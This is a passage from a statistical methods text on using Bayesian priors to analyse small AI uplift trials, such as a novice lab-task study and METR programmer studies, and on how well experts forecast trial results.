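The part of the objection that still holds is about reporting. A posterior reported alone is useless to readers who distrust the experts, because they can't see how much the experts' prior determined it. If the report also gives the trial's estimate and standard error, any reader can quickly recalculate the posterior with a different prior. Spiegelhalter, in *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas Into Health Care Evaluation*, recommends reporting results for a "community" of priors, so that people with different starting points can each find a posterior near their own. Sometimes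 experts disagree so much that they can only supply a community of priors, not a single one. In *Prospective application of Bayesian monitoring and analysis in an 'open' randomized clinical trial*, Vail, Hornbuckle and colleagues (2001) gave up on using elicited priors to monitor their trial because clinicians' opinions varied so much.

### The Colombian export trial

The closest full precedent for an uplift trial with elicited priors is a development economics study, *Bayesian Impact Evaluation With Informative Priors* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Meager, 2025). It evaluated a Colombian government programme that gave firms management consulting to help them export. Like the Active Site trial, the study was expensive, slow and small for the question it was meant to answer. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper.

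The researchers gave all 200 eligible firms a short diagnostic visit and randomly assigned 100 of them to receive about 190 hours of consulting each, worth some $13,800. Between June and October 2018, before anyone could see results, the team asked seven senior policymakers, eleven academics, and the managers of ten participating firms for their priors, using the roulette method with 20 stones per person. Each person estimated the average effect of being offered the programme, so that they could allow for firms dropping out. The team added up the stones within each group, which amounts to linear pooling with equal weights, and registered the fitted curves in advance. They also ran every analysis with a very broad default prior, to separate the experts' influence from that of the Bayesian method itself.

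All three groups expected the programme to work. On the whole it did not, but how far their posteriors moved depended on the outcome.

The experts' priors had little effect on the result for the simplest outcome, whether a firm exported at all. In the control group, 54% of firms exported in 2019. The median expected increase from the programme was 6 percentage points among academics, 10 among firms and 13 among policymakers. The estimated effect was −0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9 to +8, and the posterior intervals for all three groups were almost identical to that interval. A prior derived from the existing literature was narrower and implied a larger effect than the data supported. Its posterior moved a long way towards the estimate from the data, but not all the way.

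For the variety of exports, counted as combinations of product and destination country, the priors made the result more precise. The conventional interval for 2019 ran from −1.9 to +1.9 combinations, a width of 3.8. The firms' prior reduced the width to 2.6, and the policymakers' prior reduced it to 2.1 (from −0.03 to 2.1). Iacovone and colleagues present this as the main attraction of the method, since the priors were broadly consistent with the data. But the policymakers' 95% prior range started at +0.5, so much of the gain came from ruling out harm in advance. In 2020 the estimate was −1.7 combinations and statistically significant, and the posteriors moved only part of the way toward it. The pandemic disrupted trade that year, so this does not prove that the priors were wrong about 2019, but a prior that excludes harm will look helpful until harm occurs, and will then understate it.

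The priors decided the result for the value of exports. In 2019, 94 of the 200 firms exported nothing, the median firm exported about $5,000, and the mean was $396,000. A few very large exporters dominated the total, which made the estimate so noisy that its standard error in 2020 was about four times the median effect policymakers expected. The posteriors therefore stayed close to the elicited priors, even though the estimate was negative.

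The consequences are clearest in a calculation that the team made for the government. They asked policymakers how large an effect would justify expanding the programme, and then worked out the probability that the true effect was at least that large:

| Prior | Exports at all, 2020 | Value of exports, 2019 | Value of exports, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | 0% | 87% | 85% |
| Firms | 0% | 69% | 65% |
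| Academics | 0% | 68% | 61% |
| Broad default | 0.01% | 20% | 3% |

An official could truthfully cite a randomised trial as giving an 85% probability that the programme raised the value of exports enough to deserve expansion. That figure almost entirely reflects what officials believed before the trial, and officials also set the threshold for expansion. With the default prior, the same data give 3%. Iacovone and colleagues are open about this. They treat the fact that the trial barely changed the officials' estimate as a finding, because it shows policymakers that they learned next to nothing about export value. They asked several groups for priors partly because policymakers may have an incentive to misstate theirs. An AI developer's own staff would be in a similar position in an uplift trial.

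The Colombian results also show that the prior's weight can vary between outcomes in the same study. In the Active Site study, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 66% of the weight on the core tasks but only 31% on cell culture, where 95 people succeeded. A team with one set of experts and one trial may therefore have to describe some of its results as findings and others as little more than the panel's expectations. The economists' replication package (2024) includes the elicited priors, so anyone who doubts them can rerun the analysis with different ones.

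### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

An analyst can ask what it would take to change the mind of someone with a definite view, instead of asking what experts believe. A sceptical prior is centred on no effect and gives little probability to large effects, while an enthusiastic prior is centred on a large effect and gives little probability to no effect. Neither has to represent a real person's beliefs. A result that would persuade the sceptic that there is an effect should persuade most people, and a result that would make the enthusiast doubt the effect should leave few people believing in it.

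A common recipe fixes both with one number. Take an odds ratio of 2.7, the effect implied by the Active Site forecasts, or 1.0 on the log scale. The sceptical prior has a mean of 0 and a 5% chance of exceeding 1.0. The enthusiastic prior has a mean of 1.0 and a 5% chance of falling below 0. Both then have this standard deviation:

standard deviation = 1.0 / 1.645 = 0.61

Each prior is worth about 11 successes by the 4/v rule. The table gives the probability that AI helps under each prior, for three results already described.

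| Result | Prior weight | Flat prior | Sceptical prior | Enthusiastic prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data | – | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Los Alamos, first attempt | 85% | 89% | 69% | 98% |
| Active Site, core tasks | 56% | 36% | 41% | 84% |
| Active Site, cell culture | 24% | 96% | 93% | 99% |

Cell culture is the only one of these on which the sceptic and the enthusiast nearly agree. A real sceptic might discount it further, because it was one of several outcomes. On the core tasks they still disagree widely about whether AI helps at all, but both now think a large effect is unlikely. The enthusiast's probability that the odds ratio exceeds 2.7 drops from 50% to 12%, and the sceptic's from 5% to under 1%.

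In drug trials, a sceptical prior is the cautious choice because it guards against approving a useless drug. The FDA considers sceptical priors appropriate where several similar drugs have failed, for example, although it notes that they have not been standard practice. For dangerous capabilities, a sceptical prior is the less cautious choice, because centring it on no uplift makes a model look safer. An evaluator who copied it from medicine as the "conservative" choice would make the model easier to release. The demanding test for a claim of safety is whether the result would reassure someone who expected substantial uplift. Active Site's core tasks go some way towards that for mid-2025 models, but the Los Alamos pilot does not, since it leaves the enthusiast's odds ratio at about 3.

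Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a case in which real enthusiasts changed their minds. Ten clinicians and physicists who knew about neutron therapy for pelvic cancers were asked what they expected from a British trial comparing it with conventional radiotherapy, before they saw any results. They were mildly hopeful, and as a group gave a 28% probability that neutrons were worse. They thought routine use would be justified if neutrons raised one-year survival from 50% to at least 61.5%, and gave a 26% probability to a benefit that large. Their prior carried as much information as 48 deaths in the trial would. When a monitoring committee reviewed the trial in January 1990, 59 patients had died, and the death rate on conventional radiotherapy was about two-thirds of the rate on neutrons.

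The experts' prior therefore had 45% of the weight, yet the posterior gave a 79% probability that neutrons were worse and a 0.4% probability of a worthwhile benefit. A second prior, based on earlier trials with different doses, was even less favourable to neutrons. The committee endorsed the principal investigator's decision to stop admitting patients. The conclusion was clear despite the prior's weight because the experts had allowed for the possibility that they were wrong and the data strongly contradicted their expectations.

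### Priors that give way to surprising data

A normal prior has the same weight whether the result contradicts it or supports it. Statisticians have several ways to reduce its influence.

The crudest method is to discount the prior by a fixed amount, regardless of the data. Raising a normal prior to the power of one half doubles its variance and halves its effective sample size. The forecast prior would then be worth eight successes instead of 16, its weight in the Active Site analysis would fall from 66% to 49%, and the probability that AI helps would fall from 92% to 77%. The FDA describes this kind of discounting, known as a power prior, for data borrowed from earlier trials. The method is easy to explain, but it weakens good priors as much as bad ones.

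A heavy-tailed prior has less influence the further the data are from it. The Student-t distribution, for example, resembles a normal curve near its centre but falls away more slowly, so it treats very surprising values as unlikely rather than practically impossible. Suppose a trial with the same standard error as Active Site found an odds ratio of 0.05, which would mean that AI severely hurt participants' performance. The normal forecast prior would pull the estimate back to 0.69. A Student-t prior with the same centre, a scale of 0.5 and three degrees of freedom would leave it at 0.09.

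The choice between a Student-t and a normal prior matters much less for the result Active Site actually observed. The posterior odds ratio is 1.5 with the Student-t prior and 1.8 with the normal one. With so few successes, an observed odds ratio of 0.78 is not very surprising to someone who expected 2.7, so the Student-t prior's heavier tails have little effect.

Mixture priors are the most popular remedy, partly because they are easy to interpret. The analyst combines the experts' prior with a vague component and gives each a starting weight. The FDA suggests reading the weight on the informative component as the probability that its source applies to the new trial. Bayes' rule then updates the weights, as it does for the experts in a linear pool, so the experts' prior loses weight if it predicted the data less well than the vague component did.

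In a small trial the loss is slight. Take an equal mixture of the forecast prior and a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Each component predicts the trial's estimate with a variance equal to its own plus the sampling variance, so the density of the observed −0.25 under each (leaving out a shared constant) is:

expert component: exp(−1.25² / (2 × 0.73)) / √0.73 = 0.40

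vague component: exp(−0.25² / (2 × 4.48)) / √4.48 = 0.47

The expert component's new weight is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.47), or 46%. It has dropped only four percentage points from its starting weight of 50%, even though the trial result was on the opposite side of zero from the experts' forecast. The vague component gains so little because it spreads its predictions over a very wide range, so it gave no particular value much chance. The mixture still lowers the probability that AI helps from 92% to 62%, but nearly all of that change comes from the analyst's decision to start at 50%. Penn gives the vague component a starting weight of 20% in a worked example. With that weight, the expert component would end at 77% here.

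Widening the vague component increases the posterior weight on the expert component, so it is less cautious than it sounds. If the vague component's standard deviation were 10 instead of 2, the expert component's weight would rise from 50% to 80%, because the vague component would have predicted the observed result even less well. An analyst should therefore choose a second component that someone could believe, such as a sceptical prior, rather than the widest one the software allows.

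Mixtures do better with more data. If a trial ten times the size of Active Site had found the same odds ratio, the weight on the expert component would have dropped to 21%. The theoretical case for mixtures also concerns large samples. *Learning about Treatment Effects with Prior Studies* (2026) proves that if the mixture includes a deliberately diffuse prior, the estimate converges on the truth at the usual rate even when every earlier source is biased. That is reassuring for a company that runs experiments on millions of users, but it offers little to a team with nine successes, which also has to elicit and defend the starting weight.

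### Default priors from past trials

Analysts can also avoid depending on a particular panel by basing the prior on the results of similar trials. Gelman and colleagues suggest thinking of a prior as an approximation to the distribution of true effects across all the problems to which analysts will apply the same model. Analysts can estimate that distribution for a quantity that has been measured many times. The estimates from past trials vary both because the true effects differ and because of sampling noise, so the analyst subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the estimates, as with an expert's forecast. This gives a default prior that nobody chose to suit the trial at hand. It usually shrinks a noisy estimate towards the average of past effects, which counteracts the tendency of small studies to exaggerate effects. Where hundreds or thousands of comparable trials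 exist, as in parts of medicine, this is probably a better starting point than a flat prior or a hastily assembled panel, and analysts can then ask experts only how the new treatment differs from the usual ones.

AI uplift research is a long way from having such a record. Suppose that true log odds ratios for laboratory and attack-planning tasks vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a typical study has a sampling variance of 0.5, about the same as Active Site's primary outcome. The estimates would then have a variance of 0.25 + 0.5, or 0.75. With only 11 studies, the number in Gupta and colleagues' table, the standard error of that variance would be:

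0.75 × √(2/10) = 0.34

This standard error is larger than the 0.25 the analyst is trying to find, so the analyst could not tell from the data whether the effects are identical or very different. With 1,000 studies, the standard error would be 0.03.

Selective publication would also bias the estimate, and Gelman and colleagues warn that correcting for it requires further assumptions about how true effects are distributed. Selection may work differently in uplift research, since developers can withhold alarming results for security reasons.

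An analyst could enlarge the collection by including the far more numerous trials of AI assistance in programming, writing or customer support. That would replace the experts' judgment about the size of the effect with a judgment about which trials are comparable, and someone would still have to justify grouping novices doing laboratory work with office workers drafting emails.

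## How well experts have predicted AI uplift and other trials

Past trials can also show how far to trust experts' forecasts. In two trials of AI assistance, researchers collected forecasts before the results were public, and both times forecasters expected AI to help far more than it did. Social science has a longer record, covering dozens of studies, and forecasts there are informative but usually too high. An analyst can use such a record to correct a prior before combining it with data, although a correction based on social science may not suit AI.

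### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their overall median forecasts, used as the prior in the earlier calculations, were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Many people had reason to expect a large effect. As METR recounts, OpenAI's o3 had just outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and nobody knew how much this skill would help a beginner in the lab.

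The table gives the medians for the whole sample and for the two groups furthest apart; the biosecurity experts fell in between. The odds ratios and the last two columns are illustrative calculations from those medians.

| Group | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI | Implied odds ratio | Chance of five or fewer successes without AI, if the baseline forecast was right | Chance that AI users had four or fewer of the nine successes, if the odds ratio was right |
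|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12% | 27% | 2.7 | 9% | 7% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.2 | 43% | 12% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.6 | under 0.0001% | 25% |

The superforecasters' predictions were closest to both success rates, and the virologists' were furthest. Statistical support for these differences is weak. The clearest contrast, between virologists and everyone else on the AI arm, has a p-value of 0.065, and the other three comparisons have p-values from 0.18 to 0.73. The Forecasting Research Institute also randomly resampled its respondents many times, and the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the resamples. It calls the order robust, although the order changed in up to a quarter of them.

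The ranking also depends on what the analyst wants from the experts. Virologists badly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, yet their medians imply the smallest odds ratio, which is the closest to the observed 0.78. An analyst who needed only a prior for the log odds ratio might have done better with the virologists than with the superforecasters. (These are ratios of medians, so the typical virologist's own odds ratio could be different.)

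### What nine successes can show about the effect

The forecast for the AI arm was too high. If 27% of people with AI could complete the tasks, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes less than once in a million trials. Forecasters may have overestimated the baseline, the effect of AI, or both.

The trial provides much more information about the baseline than about the effect. The data rule out a true baseline of 30% but fit the superforecasters' 8% well. To isolate the effect, the last column of the table fixes the total at nine successes and is based only on how they divide between the arms. If the odds ratio were 2.7, AI users would have four or fewer of the nine about 7% of the time. The actual split is 4.7 times as probable if AI makes no difference as it is if the odds ratio is 2.7. Someone who had considered those two possibilities equally likely should now give the larger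 effect an 18% chance, which is a substantial drop but still far too high to rule that effect out.

The forecasts look worse when measured in percentage points. The medians imply a gain of 15 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the observed difference runs from roughly −9 to +6 points. Even the superforecasters' predicted gain of 8 points lies outside it. The forecasts look better as odds ratios because the same odds ratio means fewer percentage points at a lower baseline. If an analyst asks experts for percentages and later reports that they "got the effect wrong", the error may therefore lie mostly in their estimate of the baseline.

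Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. They now expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2030 forecasts fell between 8% and 15%. If they thought the control arm would stay at 6.6%, these figures imply odds ratios of about 1.1 for 2026 and 1.8 for 2030.

This large revision suggests that the forecasters had been quite uncertain. Their implied log odds ratio fell from 1.0 to 0.07 after a result of −0.25, so the original forecast kept only a quarter of the weight. By the method for imagined results described earlier, this corresponds to a prior with a standard deviation of about 1.2, far wider than the 0.5 assumed earlier. With the wider prior, the probability that AI helped in the Active Site trial is 54% instead of 92%. This inference is rough, because the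 respondents had also seen one another's forecasts and some may have stayed close to the 5.2% they had just read. But they were also predicting the effect of newer models, which should have pushed their answers up.

### Developers who expected to work faster

Forecasters missed by more in a trial of programmers, and chance is not a plausible explanation for that miss. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment with 16 developers working on large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each taking about two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed AI on 136 tasks and forbade it on 110. Most developers who used AI worked in the Cursor code editor with Anthropic's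 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. The researchers also gave a detailed description of the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, who predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). On the log scale, that result is 0.17 with a standard error of about 0.08, so the economists' forecast of −0.49 is more than eight standard errors away.

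After finishing the tasks, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, when it had actually slowed them down. Recruiting experts because they use AI every day may therefore improve a prior less than one would hope. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their time forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not.

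Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown. They found evidence that it was partly due to the developers' familiarity with their projects and to the projects' size and age, and they think beginners or people starting new projects could well benefit from AI. Earlier trials had found large speedups on easier coding tasks, so an expert who had read only about such tasks was working from evidence about a different setting.

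### How a prior ages

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI now cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they would not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this selection worse. Participants who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble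 saying how long each task took. The missing developers and tasks are likely to be those AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates.

Even so, the change matters to anyone who builds a prior from older results. Suppose an analyst had used the first trial as the prior for the returning developers in the second. The prior has a mean of 0.17 and a variance of 0.006, and the new result is −0.20 with a variance of 0.021. The usual update gives the old trial 77% of the weight and concludes that AI makes tasks take 9% longer. That assumes the effect stayed fixed while the tools changed. The analyst can relax the assumption by adding a variance for drift:

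variance of the aged prior = variance of the old prior + drift variance

If the effect could plausibly have moved by 0.3 on the log scale between the trials, the drift variance is 0.09 and the prior's variance rises to 0.096. The old trial's weight falls to 18%, and the estimate becomes a 12% saving. The drift of 0.3 is an assumption, but a panel could supply the figure by estimating how much the effect would differ with the models available a year later. If the panel expects progress in one direction, the prior's mean should change as well as its width. Neither experiment measured the effect of the tools available in late 2026.

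A change of setting also calls for a wider prior, as in the earlier example of applying a screen-based result to the laboratory. Schorfheide and You (2025) used estimates from baseline studies to predict those from validation studies across many groups of economic studies. The uncertainty researchers stated matched how often the predictions failed only if the studies in a group measured related effects rather than one identical effect.

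### Scoring forecasts

A scoring rule grades an expert's whole forecast, including the range, which determines how much weight the prior receives. Comparing only medians with results ignores that range. A scoring rule is proper if experts get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is proper for forecasts of an average, and the Brier score, which applies squared error to the probability of an event, is also proper.

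For ranges, a common choice is the quantile loss. Suppose an expert says there is a probability α that the result will fall below q, and the result turns out to be y:

loss = α × (y − q) if y is above q

loss = (1 − α) × (q − y) if y is below q

Suppose two experts both gave 27% as the middle value for Active Site's AI arm, but one gave a 90% range of 10% to 45% and the other a range of 3% to 60%. The actual result was 5.2%, so the expert with the wider range does better, with a total loss over the three values of 13.8 against 17.5. If the result had been 27%, the expert with the narrower range would have done better, with a loss of 1.8 against 2.9. Experts therefore gain nothing on average by overstating or understating their uncertainty.

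The Forecasting Research Institute ranked its respondents by scoring their quantile forecasts on 12 questions. The top fifth were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. All 12 questions concerned the same trial, so misjudging how hard the work was could spoil most of a person's answers. The ranking is therefore less informative than one based on 12 separate trials.

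Becker and colleagues offered outside experts up to $50 (for some, $100), less a penalty for the squared error of their forecast, but never let the payment fall below zero. That floor meant the scoring rule was no longer proper, because an expert could sometimes expect to earn more by misreporting their average forecast. Suppose an expert sees a 60% chance that AI makes no difference (a ratio of 1) and a 40% chance that it triples speed (a ratio of 3). The probability-weighted average is 1.8, which is the best answer under ordinary squared error. With the floor and a $50 maximum, answering 1.8 earns $10.80 on average, while answering 1 earns $30. The researchers knew this and preferred a rule that was easy to explain. The floor probably distorted few answers, because few experts hold such extreme views, but the rule also gave nobody a reason to state a range.

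### The record in social science

The largest collection of forecasts about trial results comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post studies and invite others to predict the results. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which attracted 53,298 forecasts between 2020 and 2024. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. In a public thread about the paper, Vivalt advises funders and policymakers to collect forecasts but to shrink the predicted effect sizes by about half.

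Smaller collections show the same bias. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) reanalysed predictions that 640 behavioural scientists made in five studies. Across 126 trials of nudges (small changes such as rewording a letter), the scientists expected an average gain of 5.0 percentage points, but the actual average was 1.6. For text messages about flu vaccination, they expected 4.5 extra vaccinations per hundred people, but the actual figure was 2.1. In both cases, someone who always predicted no effect would have had a lower squared error than the typical scientist.

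Averaging several forecasts removes only some of that error. For the nudge trials, the scientists' mean squared error was 54.6, against 7.5 for always predicting zero. Much of the 54.6 comes from random disagreement between individuals, which averaging a large group would cancel, leaving their shared bias of 3.4 points. That bias alone adds its square, 11.4, to the mean squared error, which is more than 7.5, so a panel's average would have needed shrinking to beat a forecast of zero.

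Averaging works very well where the bias is smaller. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) showed 208 academics how much effort online workers put into a key-pressing task under three kinds of incentive, then asked them to predict the effort under 15 others. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging just five experts' forecasts improved accuracy a lot. However, Bowen found that a straight-line interpolation between the three known results did at least as well as the individual economists, so part of their accuracy may have come from the results they had seen. Including one comparable trial in an uplift panel's briefing could improve its forecasts more than adding several experts.

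Experts sometimes underestimate effects. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, describe an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets and counted how many people returned them. Economists predicted that 69% would return a wallet without money and 66% one with about $94. The actual rates were 39% and 66%, so the economists missed a 27-point effect because they overestimated the return rate for wallets without money by 30 points. Evans and colleagues also report that, across 104 papers with forecasts, results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than from zero.

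Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had language models forecast 889 effects from 39 papers whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, and the models did substantially better than predicting zero or the average effect. The root mean squared error was about 0.15, nearly three times the median, so many errors were small but some were large. A model that is accurate about typical economic interventions, most of which do little, could still be far off on an unusually large effect.

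### Choosing whom to ask

The evidence gives little support for choosing experts by their credentials. DellaVigna and Vivalt found academics slightly more accurate than others, but found no benefit from expertise in the study's own field. DellaVigna and Pope found no benefit from academic rank, citations or having written on the topic. However, *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* found that social scientists with expertise in the particular domain were more accurate at predicting trends such as political polarisation, although social scientists on average did no better than simple statistical models.

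The case for skilled forecasters is better, though not overwhelming. In an update on Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, the researcher David Rhys Bernard reports that his forecasters predicted both the short-run and long-run effects of trials better than academics did. Forecasters' advantage in the Active Site survey is consistent with this. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. A panel that includes both groups is a sensible hedge. Laboratory experts can explain where novices fail, and forecasters can help turn those explanations into numbers.

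Self-reported confidence is a poor way to choose between experts. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate, which Vivalt attributes to differences between people. The same person's forecasts are slightly more accurate when that person feels more confident. An analyst can therefore take some account of an expert's confidence on different questions, but should hesitate to give one expert more weight than another for offering a narrower range. Logarithmic pooling gives more weight to narrower ranges, which is another argument for linear pooling with equal weights.

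### Correcting a prior with a track record

If a panel has forecast earlier trials, the analyst can regress the results on the forecasts, using the log odds ratio for both:

result = a + b × forecast + error

A perfectly unbiased panel would have a = 0 and b = 1. A slope of 0.5 means that when the panel predicts an effect one unit larger, the actual effect tends to be only half a unit larger. For a new forecast with mean m, the corrected prior is:

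corrected mean = a + b × m

corrected variance = variance of the errors − average sampling variance + uncertainty about the line

The formula subtracts the sampling variance for the same reason as when an expert forecasts an observed result. The last term accounts for the uncertainty in a and b when they are estimated from a short record. The resulting variance replaces the one the experts stated. An analyst who prefers to start from the experts' ranges can rescale them instead. If their 90% ranges contained only 60% of past results, and the forecast errors were roughly normal, the ranges should be about twice as wide.

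No panel has a long record on AI uplift, so the following numbers are invented, apart from the slope. Suppose the Active Site forecasters had predicted 30 earlier trials, with a = 0, b = 0.5, an error variance of 0.64 and an average sampling variance of 0.30. Uncertainty about the line adds 0.03:

corrected mean = 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5

corrected variance = 0.64 − 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.37

The corrected standard deviation is 0.61, compared with the 0.5 assumed for the original prior. The table shows each version of the prior updated with the Active Site result.

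| Prior | Centre (odds ratio) | Standard deviation | Posterior odds ratio | Probability that AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.7 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 92% |
| Mean halved | 1.65 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 72% |
| Mean halved, spread widened | 1.65 | 0.61 | 1.2 | 65% |

Most of the change comes from halving the mean. The record must exclude the trial under analysis, or that trial's result would count twice.

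The slope is also hard to estimate. If the 30 forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope's standard error would be about 0.3. With six trials it would be about 0.7, and the analyst could not tell whether a panel's forecasts deserved full trust or none. For now, an uplift team would have to use a slope estimated from social science.

### Whether the correction transfers to AI

Borrowing the slope is risky because it depends on the effects being forecast as well as on the forecasters. Many social science interventions have effects near zero, so a forecaster who expects a substantial effect is usually wrong. But access to an AI model can change performance a great deal. In the study of novices doing biology tasks on computers, it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four. Halving every forecast would shrink correct predictions of large effects along with the mistaken ones.

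AI also changes faster than reminder letters do. The Active Site forecasters and METR's experts both expected too much of models from 2025. Their errors could reflect a lasting habit of overrating AI, or a period when benchmark scores had run ahead of practical usefulness. Forecasters who learned from those errors might now expect too little of newer models. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that benchmark performance has already been exceeding most forecasters' near-term expectations.

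Like a sceptical prior, shrinking experts' predictions is not the cautious choice for dangerous capabilities, because it lowers the estimated risk. A developer that mechanically applied the factor of one half would be lowering its estimate of biological risk on the basis of evidence from social science.

Better forecasting records are coming. The Agency Fund's *Forecast the results of social science RCTs* announces a competition whose first round opens in December 2026, with $500,000 in prizes for methods that predict unpublished trial results. But the competition covers social science, so an uplift team would still need forecasts of uplift trials, collected from the same kinds of experts and scored on the same scale. Until those exist, the slope is uncertain, and the analyst should give results for more than one value. With the wider spread from the example, the Active Site data give a 65%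 probability that AI helps if the slope is 0.5, and 84% if it is 1.

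## Testing the prior and the conclusion's dependence on it

In the calculations so far, the probability that AI helped with Active Site's core tasks ranges from 36% to 92%, depending on the prior. An analyst who publishes one of those figures should be able to say whether the prior implies trial results that an expert would believe, whether the observed results contradict it, and whether the conclusion would hold under a different reasonable prior. Each question needs its own check, because a prior can do well on one and badly on another.

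### Simulating the trial before it happens

In a prior predictive check, the analyst draws a baseline and an effect at random from the prior, simulates a trial with those values, and repeats this several thousand times. Experts then judge whether the simulated results are believable.

The check is most useful when a model has several priors, because priors that look sensible alone can imply something odd together. For example, the illustrative forecast prior for Active Site gives the log odds ratio a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the earlier prior for the baseline is centred on 12% with a 95% range of 5% to 27%. With these priors, roughly 5 to 47 of the 77 people with AI would complete the core tasks in 95% of simulated trials, and the true success rate with AI has an 8% probability of exceeding one half. A scientist who has watched beginners contaminate their cell cultures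 might reject that 8% figure. The analyst would then ask whether the baseline is too uncertain, the effect is too large, or the two should be linked so that a high baseline goes with a smaller odds ratio.

Deliberately vague priors often fail this check. For example, a normal prior on the baseline log odds with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 gives a 65% probability that the true success rate is either below 1% or above 99%, and nobody who believed that would run a trial.

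The check should come before the results arrive, because someone who already knows that four people succeeded will find it hard to judge whether 47 was believable beforehand.

### Whether the data contradict the prior

Once the results are in, the analyst can compare them with what the prior predicted. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, divided a Bayesian model into a predictive part, for criticising the model, and a posterior part, for estimation. In his check, the analyst assesses whether the observed data would be surprising under the predictive part. If so, the prior or the rest of the model could be at fault.

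In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) first check the model without using the prior, then check the prior using only a minimal sufficient statistic, the smallest summary that keeps all the information the data contain about the parameter. For a single success rate, that is the number of successes. The order of successes and failures might be evidence that participants were copying one another, which is a problem with the model, but it is not evidence about whether the prior was right.

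Their p-value is the probability, under the prior, of a result at least as improbable as the observed one. In one of their examples, the prior is a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 20, which has a mean success rate of 20%. Nine successes in ten attempts give a p-value of 0.0001, a clear conflict between the prior and the data, while one success gives 0.74.

For a normal prior and a roughly normal estimate, the check takes one line:

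z = (y − m) / √(τ² + s²)

The denominator combines the prior's spread with the trial's sampling noise, as in any forecast of an observed result. For the forecast prior and the Active Site estimate:

z = (−0.25 − 1.0) / √(0.25 + 0.48) = −1.47

The two-sided p-value is 0.14, so there is no conflict at the usual 5% threshold, even though the experts expected a benefit and the estimate suggests harm. Penn also expresses such p-values in bits. This result carries 2.8 bits of surprise, slightly less than three heads in a row from a fair coin. It looks even less surprising in an exact calculation. Given nine successes in total, the probability that AI users would have four or fewer of them, averaged over the prior, is 11%, compared with 7% in the same tail of the normal approximation.

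Penn's software reports several other measures, including a "surprise index" that divides the gap by the prior's standard deviation. That index is 2.5 here, but it overstates the conflict because it ignores sampling noise. Penn points out that the measures all depend on the same gap between prior and data, so five measures that agree are not five separate pieces of evidence.

The answer also depends on which part of the prior the analyst checks. According to *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015), Evans and Moshonov also developed checks for separate components, so that an analyst can trace a failure to its source. Adding the baseline prior to the Active Site example gives these results:

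| What the analyst checks | p-value |
|---|---|
| Success rate without AI | 0.33 |
| Success rate with AI | 0.03 |
| Both rates together | 0.09 |
| Odds ratio | 0.14 |

Of the four checks, only the one on the success rate with AI has a p-value below 0.05. The experts overestimated how many AI users would succeed, but the data cannot show how much of that error came from their estimate of the baseline and how much from their estimate of the effect. An analyst who chose a check after seeing all four p-values could report either a conflict or none, so the protocol should name the check in advance.

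### Why small trials rarely flag a bad prior

The conflict test has more power when the study's estimate is more precise, but more participants do not always mean more precision. METR's 2025 trial of programmers had only 16 participants but covered 246 timed tasks, and its estimate has a standard error of about 0.08 on the log time scale. Economists had predicted a log change of −0.49, and the result was 0.17. If their prior had a standard deviation of 0.25, which puts "no effect" about two standard deviations from the centre, as in the Active Site prior, then z is 2.5 and the p-value is 0.01. If METR's standard error had been as large relative to the prior's spread as it was in the Active Site study, the same gap between prediction and result would have given a p-value of 0.12.

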